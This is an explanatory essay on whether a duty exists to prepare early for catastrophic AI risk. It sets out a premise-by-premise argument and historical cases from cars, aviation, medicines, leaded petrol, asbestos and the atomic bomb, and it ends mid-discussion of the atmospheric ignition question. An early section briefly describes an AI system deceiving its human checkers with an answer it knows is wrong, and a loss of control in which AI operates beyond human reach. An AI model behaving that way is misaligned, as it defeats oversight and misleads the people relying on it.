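# Is there a moral duty to prepare for catastrophic AI risk, and must it be done earlier than for past technologies?

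## The two questions and what each depends on

Preparing for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) means taking steps against a very large harm from AI before any such harm has happened. With earlier technologies, such as cars and aircraft, societies usually allowed people to use them first and wrote most of the safety rules after seeing what went wrong. Many people now argue that AI is too dangerous for that method, and that someone therefore has a moral duty to prepare.

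That argument combines a claim about duty with a claim about timing, and people often make the two together. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published its first assessment of AI. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Knowing of a danger bears on responsibility because it removes ignorance as an excuse. The claim about timing needs separate evidence about AI, to show whether waiting would make the danger worse.

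The moral question is whether anyone has a duty to prepare for catastrophic AI risk, and how strong that duty is. The answer depends on who can help, how much they would have to give up to do so, how much weight a small chance of vast harm deserves, and whether people alive now owe anything to people not yet born. The factual question is whether AI requires earlier action than cars or aircraft did. The answer depends on how large the first harm from AI would be, what signs would come before it, and how long people would have to act on them.

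The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A school has a duty to keep its playground safe, and it can mostly meet that duty by inspecting the swings and mending what breaks. If AI is like the playground, governments and developers have a real duty and can meet it as their predecessors did with cars. A gardener, by contrast, has to cover tomatoes before a frost because covering them afterwards is useless, but wrongs nobody by letting them die. Similarly, action on AI could work only if taken early, and still not be anyone's duty, perhaps because it would require more sacrifice than others can fairly demand.

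*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper that examines possible routes to human extinction without predicting it, states the factual question neutrally. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators over time. Their history shows that institutions can improve, but not whether the safeguards on a particular use of AI will be good enough.

### What an advanced AI system is, and three ways it can do harm

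"Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers make such a system by training a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Further training then refines the system's behaviour. No programmer writes that behaviour line by line, and developers still understand the system's inner workings poorly. Many systems now operate as agents, planning, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps with little human oversight.

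Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of a system that produces a confident answer that gets past its human checkers, even though the system has learned that the answer is wrong. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

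Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as attacking a country's critical infrastructure. Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, since a system that does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential techniques for aligning AI plausibly make misuse easier.

An accident is a harm that nobody intended and that the system lacked the information to predict. Shah and colleagues call these "mistakes". They imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, compares such failures to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of a single missing hyphen. In everyday speech "accident" has a wider meaning, and "learning from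 accidents" usually means learning from any harm that has already happened, whatever the cause. The conditions below use this wider sense.

The distinction matters for timing because ordinary engineering works better against some of the three dangers than others. Shah and colleagues expect testing and staged release to cut the risk from accidents drastically, since no adversary is trying to defeat the safeguards. Misuse involves a person who looks for gaps in them, and Shah and colleagues plan for a misaligned system as if it were an adversary too.

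### How large a harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very many deaths or the breakdown of a society, whether or not recovery is possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential risks are therefore one kind of catastrophic risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished them from other risks by how many people a danger affects and whether they could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible and affect everyone, but he counted it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually rebuild.

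In both terms, "risk" means risk given the evidence people have at the time. An unloaded gun pointed at someone is a risk in this sense if nobody in the room can tell that it is unloaded. Similarly, people could have a duty to prepare for a catastrophe that was never going to happen.

Shah and colleagues write about "severe harm", a category with a blurry boundary. They include anything that would permanently destroy humanity and exclude the crash of a self-driving car, because fatal crashes already happen regularly with human drivers. They say that society, rather than their company, should decide where the line falls between those two.

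### When learning from accidents works

The reactive approach is to let people use a technology, watch for harm, and then fix what caused it. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and recommend it for most AI risks, with monitoring and incident reports at each wider release. They favor it because early rules are often bad. They note that when the United States lifted economic controls on its airlines, the public gained a great deal and safety did not suffer. But they think the reactive approach is insufficient for severe harms.

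The pre-emptive approach is to find and reduce a danger before it causes the harm in question, even if it has already caused smaller harms. Suppose a builder sees a colleague slip from the second rung of a ladder and ties the ladder down before anyone climbs to the roof. The builder is reacting to a small fall but still pre-empting a fatal one. Similarly, acting early on AI means acting before a catastrophe, though AI may already have hurt people by then.

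The reactive approach can work only if the first harms are survivable and people notice them, can find their cause, and can apply a fix before much worse harm follows.

The condition of survivability requires that whoever does the learning survives the failure. Learning to ride a bicycle meets this condition, because a child who falls scrapes a knee and learns something about balance. A fatal car crash also meets it, because engineers and lawmakers can study the wreck even though the driver died. Extinction leaves nobody to learn, which is why Bostrom called the reactive approach unworkable for existential risks. A catastrophe short of extinction is harder to classify, since the survivors could learn from it, but no one would knowingly accept that much harm for the sake of a lesson.

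Harm can be hard to notice when evidence of it builds up slowly. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how the United States regulated dangerous technologies, treats slow feedback as one of the main reasons trial and error fails. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. Harm can also go unnoticed when there are too many potential sources to monitor. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals commercially, far too many for regulators to watch each one closely.

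Learning from harm also depends on identifying its cause. A family that falls ill after a meal can avoid a second illness if it works out that the shellfish caused the first. If it ate from twenty dishes at a wedding, it may learn only that something it ate was bad. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies manage risks more effectively, and with less conflict, when how the harm occurs is well identified. This holds even for new technologies, so novelty alone does not prevent learning.

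The condition about the fix requires that the fix can be made in time. A driver whose brakes begin to squeal can usually get new pads fitted before the brakes fail, because the repair is known, a garage can do it, and there are enough days in between. For a society, the equivalent of the garage is what the law review article calls control capacity, the legal, political and managerial means to adopt a response and carry it out. A government can fully understand a danger and still lack these means.

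The conditions apply to particular harms, and one technology can cause very different kinds of harm, so comparing AI as a whole to the car is too coarse. A reference that an AI system invents in a student's essay meets all four conditions, because the damage is small and anyone who looks the reference up will find the error and can delete it. An irreversible loss of control over an AI system would fail at least one. A failed condition does not make disaster certain, however. Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that regulators had done their job badly, but found that the United States had so far avoided catastrophe from the technologies they studied. They raised luck and delayed harm as possible explanations, but they also found regulators using strategies that did not depend on waiting for errors, such as testing for dangers in advance and assuming the worst where little was known.

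### The window for response

The deadline can be made more exact. The window for response is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which nobody can correct it. A sign is usable if it is clear enough for people to act on. Call the length of this window *W*, and let *R* be the time a response needs from the decision to act until it takes effect. Then:

- if *R* ≤ *W*, people can wait for the sign and still act in time;
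- if *R* > *W*, they have to begin at least *R* − *W* before the sign appears.

Suppose new safety rules take three years to write and enforce (*R*), and a danger leaves one year between its first clear sign and the point of no return (*W*). Work on the rules must then begin at least two years before that sign. Preparation can also lengthen *W*, through monitoring that reveals the first sign earlier, and shorten *R*, through plans drafted in advance.

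Preparing before a sign of danger appears means acting on weak evidence, and researchers call the resulting choice the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late to use it, though the panel judges the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

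Shah and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers work now on dangers that could arise in ways they can foresee, and defer more speculative ones until they know more. This relies on the paper's stated assumption that AI abilities do not leap suddenly when the computing power and research behind them grow gradually. If that holds, and safety research keeps pace, developers should be able to foresee a deferred danger before it arrives. If abilities do leap, developers could have almost no time to prepare for some of those dangers.

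### The argument for a duty to prepare early

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint that makes the case for preparing in four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger; uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the risk; and prudence demands precaution. The last premise appeals to prudence, which is a reason to look after one's own interests, so a duty to other people needs a further argument. None of the four premises covers whether people could learn from smaller harms along the way.

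*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the steps further in its analysis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. It divides their claim that the catastrophe would be irreversible into two claims, that the first lethal failure allows no second try and that misalignment stays hidden until control is already lost. Of the four conditions, the first claim concerns survivability and the second concerns noticing. The book also concludes that countries should shut down the development of the most advanced AI now, through an international treaty. According to the paper, that conclusion needs two more claims, that a treaty is the best remedy and that it cannot wait, and the book argues for these far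 less fully than for the claim that building superintelligent AI causes catastrophe.

The version below therefore ends in a duty to prepare early and leaves the choice of measures open.

1. Advanced AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. For at least some of the catastrophes it could cause, one or more of the four conditions fails, so that people who wait to learn from harm will act too late.
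3. Measures that people could take beforehand, on the evidence they would have at that point, would appreciably lower the chance of such a catastrophe or limit the damage.
4. Those measures are worth what they cost, including the benefits of AI that they delay or prevent.
5. Identifiable people or institutions are in a position to take them.
6. Anyone who can appreciably reduce the risk of a catastrophe to others, at a cost worth bearing, has a duty to do so, even without proof that the harm would otherwise come.
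7. Therefore those people or institutions have a duty to prepare before the harm, and waiting to learn from it would not fulfil that duty.

The comparison with cars and aircraft depends on premise 2. Without it, some duty to prepare may remain, but close monitoring and quick repair could be enough to meet it. Premise 6 is the moral principle, and a person can reject it while accepting every factual claim above it. Premise 4 is partly factual, since economists can estimate how much income or medical progress would be lost by delaying AI, but whether a given cut in risk is worth that loss is partly a value judgement.

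The strength of the duty depends on the numbers in premises 1, 3 and 4. One way to combine them is to multiply. If an event would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. By this calculation, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a large expense. One worry is that nobody can measure a probability of one in a million for an event without precedent, and a slightly different guess would greatly change the strength of the duty.

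Shah and colleagues point out that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may accomplish very little. Preparation might then work if all the developers took part and fail if any of them acted alone. In that case, the measure that premise 3 calls for would be an agreement among them, and premise 5 would require someone who could bring it about.

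## Cars, aircraft and medicines made safer after accidents, since 1908

In September 1908 Orville Wright was demonstrating his airplane to the United States Army when a propeller blade cracked and it dived into the ground. The crash badly injured Wright and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered airplane. Two weeks later Henry Ford's company put the Model T on sale. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 751 American road deaths for 1908.

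Accidents led to most of the big safety reforms in cars and aircraft. But the Wrights worked on safety before they had an engine, and carmakers left known remedies unused for decades, so the usual account that safety rules came only after people got hurt is about half right. How well people learned from accidents depended on the four conditions: whether the first harms were survivable, and whether people noticed them, found the cause and applied a fix in time.

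### Cars

Americans drive far more than they did in 1908, so the number of deaths alone is a poor guide to how dangerous driving is. The usual measure is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), except those for 2025. Those are estimates from the federal regulator of car safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

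| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 751 | 40.59 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1984 | 44,377 | 2.58 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The newest official figures, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, are 16,750 traffic deaths in the first half of 2026 and a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled.

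The rate fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before the federal government had set any general safety standards for cars, and by another 80% between 1966 and 2025. So people were learning long before the 1966 law, but they were learning about roads and drivers and leaving the car itself alone. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the Federal Highway Administration, describes an industry that supported better roads and more skilful drivers for decades while it made its cars bigger, faster and more powerful.

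Driving became safer per mile, but people also drove more. Road deaths per 100,000 people were almost exactly the same in 1997 as in 1921, according to PBS.

In a crash, the car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the Modern Seat Belt* recounts that doctors in the 1930s understood this second collision well enough to urge manufacturers to fit seat belts as standard. Nash, an American carmaker, offered lap belts in 1949. In 1956, Ford marketed a car on its safety features, and when it sold badly, the industry dropped safety from its advertising. Volvo fitted the modern belt, which crosses both lap and chest, in 1959.

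In November 1965 a young lawyer named Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers for deaths that safety campaigners usually blamed on "the nut behind the wheel". He told a Senate hearing that people will always make mistakes, and that building cars that protected them in a crash was a more lasting remedy than asking everyone to drive perfectly.

General Motors hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Ralph Nader, a critic of car safety. A guard noticed two of them following him into a Senate office building. When the subcommittee's chief counsel heard about it, he told the chairman he thought the news had ensured that a strong safety bill would pass. The president of General Motors apologised at a televised hearing, and in the summer of 1966 the Senate approved the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to none. Crashes had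 killed tens of thousands of people a year since the 1920s, and nothing about them had changed in 1966. Congress acted on the evidence only after a scandal over a company's conduct.

The causes of the deaths were less clear than Nader's book suggests. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the act in September 1966, he complained that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft road shoulders, drunk drivers or deer caused more accidents. The first head of the new safety agency, the physician William Haddon, studied crashes as epidemiologists study disease. According to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a review by the CDC, the federal public health agency, he separated the contributions of the person, the vehicle and the road before, during and after a crash, and his agency then worked on each.

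New cars had to have lap belts from 1968 and combined lap-and-shoulder belts in the front from 1973, but most people didn't wear them. CDC puts belt use at about 11% in 1981, three years before New York became the first state to require drivers to buckle up.

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA researcher, estimated that safety technology in vehicles saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. For each year, he worked backwards from records of people who died. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on collisions in modern cars. Earlier comparisons of cars with and without air bags imply that 510 would have died without air bags. Without seat belts as well, 879 would have died, and with the rigid steering columns of 1960, the number would have reached 1,000. In this example, air bags, seat belts and less rigid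 steering columns would together have saved 619 drivers.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many lives faster learning could have saved. By 2012, safety technology and seat belt use were preventing 56% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among people in cars and light trucks. If they had prevented that share in every year since 1960, about 690,000 more people would have survived. This is an upper limit, since nobody in 1960 could have built the electronics that stop a modern car from skidding.

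A fairer estimate counts only a remedy that was already available. Between 1984 and 1988, as states passed seat belt laws, the share of deaths prevented rose by eleven percentage points. If it had been that much higher throughout the period from 1973 to 1984, just under 50,000 fewer people would have died. Even that estimate is probably too high, because many older cars in the 1970s had only lap belts or no belts.

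Learning from accidents made some deaths unavoidable, because measuring whether a safety device works takes many crashes. NHTSA's 2004 count of lives saved left out anti-skid systems and curtain air bags that were already on sale, because too few cars fitted with them had crashed. Fixes can also do harm. Early frontal air bags endangered children in the front seat, which led to redesigned bags and advice to put children in the back.

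Cars nevertheless easily meet the condition of survivability. The worst year relative to population was 1937, when crashes killed 30.8 of every 100,000 Americans, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. This was a terrible loss, but it left the country entirely able to study the problem. People noticed the deaths immediately. They disagreed about the cause for decades, and then lacked the political means to impose the fix. Although the response took around fifty years, the window for response never closed. A seat belt law passed in 1984 saved people in 1985 just as well as a law passed in 1960 would have done.

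### Aircraft

Some inventors consider the dangers before they build, as the Wright brothers did. They had read about Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who died in 1896 after losing control of his glider. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Brothers' 1900 Kite and Glider Experiments*, their reading convinced them that earlier experimenters had failed mainly because a pilot could not balance and steer the craft in the air. They therefore worked on control first and left the engine until last.

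From 1900 to 1902, the Wright brothers tested their machines by flying them as kites and made more than a thousand piloted glides, according to NASA's *Unpowered Aircraft (1900 -1902)*. NASA says their 1902 glider was the first aircraft a pilot could control on all three axes, which meant the pilot could raise or lower its nose, turn it left or right, and tilt its wings. The brothers turned to powering it only after that, according to the National Park Service's *Road to First Flight*.

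The Wright brothers prepared for accidents, but they still relied on trial and error, arranging their trials so that a mistake would usually be small. This reduced the danger but did not remove it, as Selfridge's death showed. It also did little for the safety of airlines, which faced problems the brothers never had to deal with, such as bad weather, crowded skies and tired pilots.

The first American law on air safety was the Air Commerce Act of 1926. It told the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify that aircraft were fit to fly, and investigate accidents. Much of the industry wanted the law because fear kept passengers from buying tickets. American aviation therefore had government approval of designs before sale within two decades of the first death. American cars have never needed such approval. Their makers certify that new models meet the federal standards, and NHTSA checks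 afterwards.

Approval did not prevent disasters with the De Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that in 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its fleet. Engineers suspected a fire and modified the aircraft to guard against that and every other fault they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

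Investigators at Farnborough in England then put an entire Comet fuselage in a tank of water. An airliner's cabin swells slightly each time it climbs, because the air inside is at a higher pressure than the air outside, and shrinks again when it lands. The engineers could imitate years of flights in weeks by repeatedly pumping water into the cabin and letting it out. They used water because it barely compresses, so the cabin would split when it failed, whereas compressed air would have made it explode and destroyed the evidence.

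After a total of 3,057 real and simulated flights, the metal tore open at the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue, which also makes a paper clip snap after repeated bending, even though no single bend is strong enough to break it.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had survived many thousands of simulated flights. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to twice its normal pressure to prove its strength, and the inquiry concluded that this had toughened the metal around the windows. The company had run the right test on an unrepresentative section. The second crash shows why finding the cause is a separate condition from noticing the harm. Everyone noticed the first crash, but the fix that followed addressed a different problem and did not prevent the second.

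In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were in airspace where pilots, rather than controllers, were responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The cause and the remedy, a national system of air traffic control, were both clear. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act in 1958, creating the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

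Flying has since become much safer. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) report in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that in 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with 1 in 29 million in the United States or European Union in recent years. The risk also kept falling worldwide after the early jet age. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the risk of death per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

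Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with the improvement in aviation safety. Regulation surely contributed, but jet engines also proved far more reliable than piston engines, and airlines had their own reasons to prevent fatal crashes. We can't observe how safety would have changed without the FAA, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation worldwide, according to *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* by James Higgins, an aviation professor at the University of North Dakota. Higgins writes that for decades investigators reconstructed each crash and added a safeguard against its cause, such as a warning for pilots who were about to land with the wheels up. In 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies formed a group to look for hazards before they caused crashes. Analysts now examine recordings from ordinary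 flights, so they can see that planes are starting to approach a runway too fast before one crashes. Staff can report their own mistakes anonymously and without punishment, and the airlines share what they learn.

The aviation industry still learns from experience, but much of that experience now comes from near misses. This is possible because milder versions of a crash usually happen far more often than the crash itself. Hundreds of planes land badly for every one that runs off the end of the runway.

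Two recent disasters show that even this system can fail. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when data from a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and approved the design. In October 2018 a faulty reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. Its analysts estimated that without a redesign about fifteen more such crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157 people.

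The FAA did not clear the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX to fly again until November 2020, twenty months after the second crash, so the permanent fix came far too late to prevent that crash. Grounding the fleet, however, took the FAA only three days after the second crash. It could have done so in the more than four months between the two crashes, but it misjudged how urgently it needed to act.

The other disaster was in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport and 67 people died. Investigators searched the records and found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around that airport. The data that Higgins describes existed, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on it.

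### Medicines

In the autumn of 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections. To dissolve it, the company's chemist used diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting relative of antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous, because no law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children.

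In this case, people learned from the harm quickly. Patients died within days or weeks of taking the medicine, doctors connected the deaths to it, and chemists identified the solvent. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then traced nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made. The FDA could legally seize the medicine because its label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to take it off the shelves.

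A bill to strengthen the FDA had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938 and required companies to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it.

That law largely protected the United States from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that many pregnant women took for nausea. Eguiluz and colleagues put the number of babies born with severe physical abnormalities at more than 10,000. An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, found the evidence of safety insufficient. Under the 1938 act, a drug could go on sale if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, so Kelsey kept sending the application back for more data. She was still asking for data in November 1961, when a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to the birth defects and the German manufacturer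 withdrew it. Fewer than twenty affected babies are known to have been born in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

A rule adopted after a hundred deaths in 1937 therefore spared a large number of American children from birth defects a generation later. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused these defects, but her job required her to refuse a drug until its maker had shown that it was safe.

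Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying since 1959, with little success, to pass a drug bill concerned largely with prices. The near miss with thalidomide then led Congress to strengthen the law. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and required the FDA to approve it expressly.

Requiring approval also does harm, which is harder to see because it falls on patients who never receive a drug. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the amendments. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were being introduced in other countries too, and that researchers may have already found the drugs that were easiest to discover.

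Eguiluz and colleagues overstate the effect of the 1962 amendments when they write that these ensured such a disaster "would not occur again". The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) passed the full approval process in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

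Thalidomide and rofecoxib differed mostly in how visible their harm was. Thalidomide affected far fewer people than rofecoxib may have, but babies with severely shortened limbs are so rare that a few dozen in one city will alarm any doctor. Heart attacks in older people happen every day, and one caused by a drug looks like any other.

### Harm that came slowly

Cars, aircraft and poisoned medicine killed people soon after use and close to where they were used, which made it easier to identify the cause. Fixing products after they had caused harm worked worst when the victims fell ill years later and somewhere else.

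General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive died of lead poisoning, some of them after going violently mad. In response to this clear early signal, the manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a public conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that the danger to the public would build up so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before anyone understood the danger.

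A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that effects might appear after longer exposure, and recommended further study. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the lead industry did most of that research. The United States began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, seventy-one years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol at petrol stations, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

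If that estimate is roughly right, leaded petrol killed more people in its worst years than civil aviation has in its whole history. The deaths lacked the drama of a plane crash and left no wreckage for investigators to examine.

The committee of 1926 acted with some care. It looked for sick people, found few, and admitted that a few months were too short to settle the matter. Its mistake was to let the fuel stay on sale across the country while leaving the sellers to study its effects.

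Studies in Britain and the United States connected smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 American cigarette companies took out newspaper advertisements promising to support research into the question, and for decades afterwards they insisted that nobody had proved the link. Warnings appeared on American packets in 1966, and most restrictions on smoking in workplaces and restaurants came in the 1990s or later. When safety measures depend on establishing the cause of harm, an interested party can delay them by disputing the cause, and a long enough delay serves it nearly as well as winning the argument.

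Asbestos shows that when regulators act only after people have been harmed, even a ban can come too late for those already exposed. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that sharp asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain introduced rules on dust in some asbestos factories in 1931 and banned the last form of the material in 1999. But mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears between twenty and fifty years after a person breathes in the fibres, and more than 2,000 people a year in Britain were still dying of it in the early 2020s.

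Repairing a car's bad brakes protects the driver right away. A ban on asbestos protects people who have not yet inhaled it, but does nothing for a builder who inhaled it in 1975. By the time that builder starts coughing, the chance to prevent the disease has been gone for decades.

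## Dangers that people prepared for in advance, 1934 to 2000

Governments have sometimes acted on a danger before it did serious harm. This clearly worked at least once, when they agreed in 1987 to cut the gases destroying the ozone layer, decades before the loss would have become a catastrophe. Repairing the world's computers before 2000 was probably worth doing too, though people spent more than they needed to. In both cases, people could measure the problem or test the repair in advance. Those who acted on a danger that nobody could yet observe achieved much less, and the best example is the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb.

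### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, those two could make other atoms release four, and so on, until the reaction gave off enormous energy. He applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936.

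In 1935, Szilárd also proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Weart recounts this in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' own papers.

Leading British physicists ignored Szilárd, and they had a good reason. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a nuclear historian, told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilárd's colleagues disagreed with him because his patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody knew to exist. Szilárd planned to start his search with iridium, which would not have worked. Historians still disagree about whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's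 summary of Grace's study of Szilárd, the patent did neither.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Szilárd saw that fission might supply the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction, and he asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, first replied "Nuts!" but in March 1939 agreed to hold back his results if the majority wanted that. Other American laboratories and two prominent British physicists joined in.

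The plan then depended on Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which refused. According to Weart, the French doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing credit and research money to rivals. They had also read a news agency's mistaken report that Americans had published the same finding. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

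The secrecy campaign had more success in 1940, once Europe was at war. Szilárd persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. By that summer, a committee of physicists was screening all American papers on fission.

Fermi's carbon measurement mattered because most reactor designs need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. German physicists concluded that carbon absorbed too many, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

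Later research makes this less likely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that the German graphite really was too impure to use, and that the Americans succeeded mainly because they had access to exceptionally pure petroleum coke for making theirs. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed.

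According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning him that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter was an unusual precaution because it aimed to reduce the danger of a German bomb by hastening an American one. Roosevelt set up a small committee. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb arrived, because the main push came from a British report in 1941. Ord gives Szilárd more credit for getting the government involved, but he too describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known Germany would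 fail.

MIRI concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. That is a fair way to judge a precaution, since nobody in 1939 could know that the project would stall for other reasons. But it means that nobody can point to a harm that his foresight prevented.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. The bomb would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth, and its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat that would fuse more nitrogen. Nobody could safely test this. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk.

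The physicists answered it by comparing how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast electrons in the air would radiate energy away. If the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, the fire would go out. Where they did not know a quantity, they assumed a dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough.

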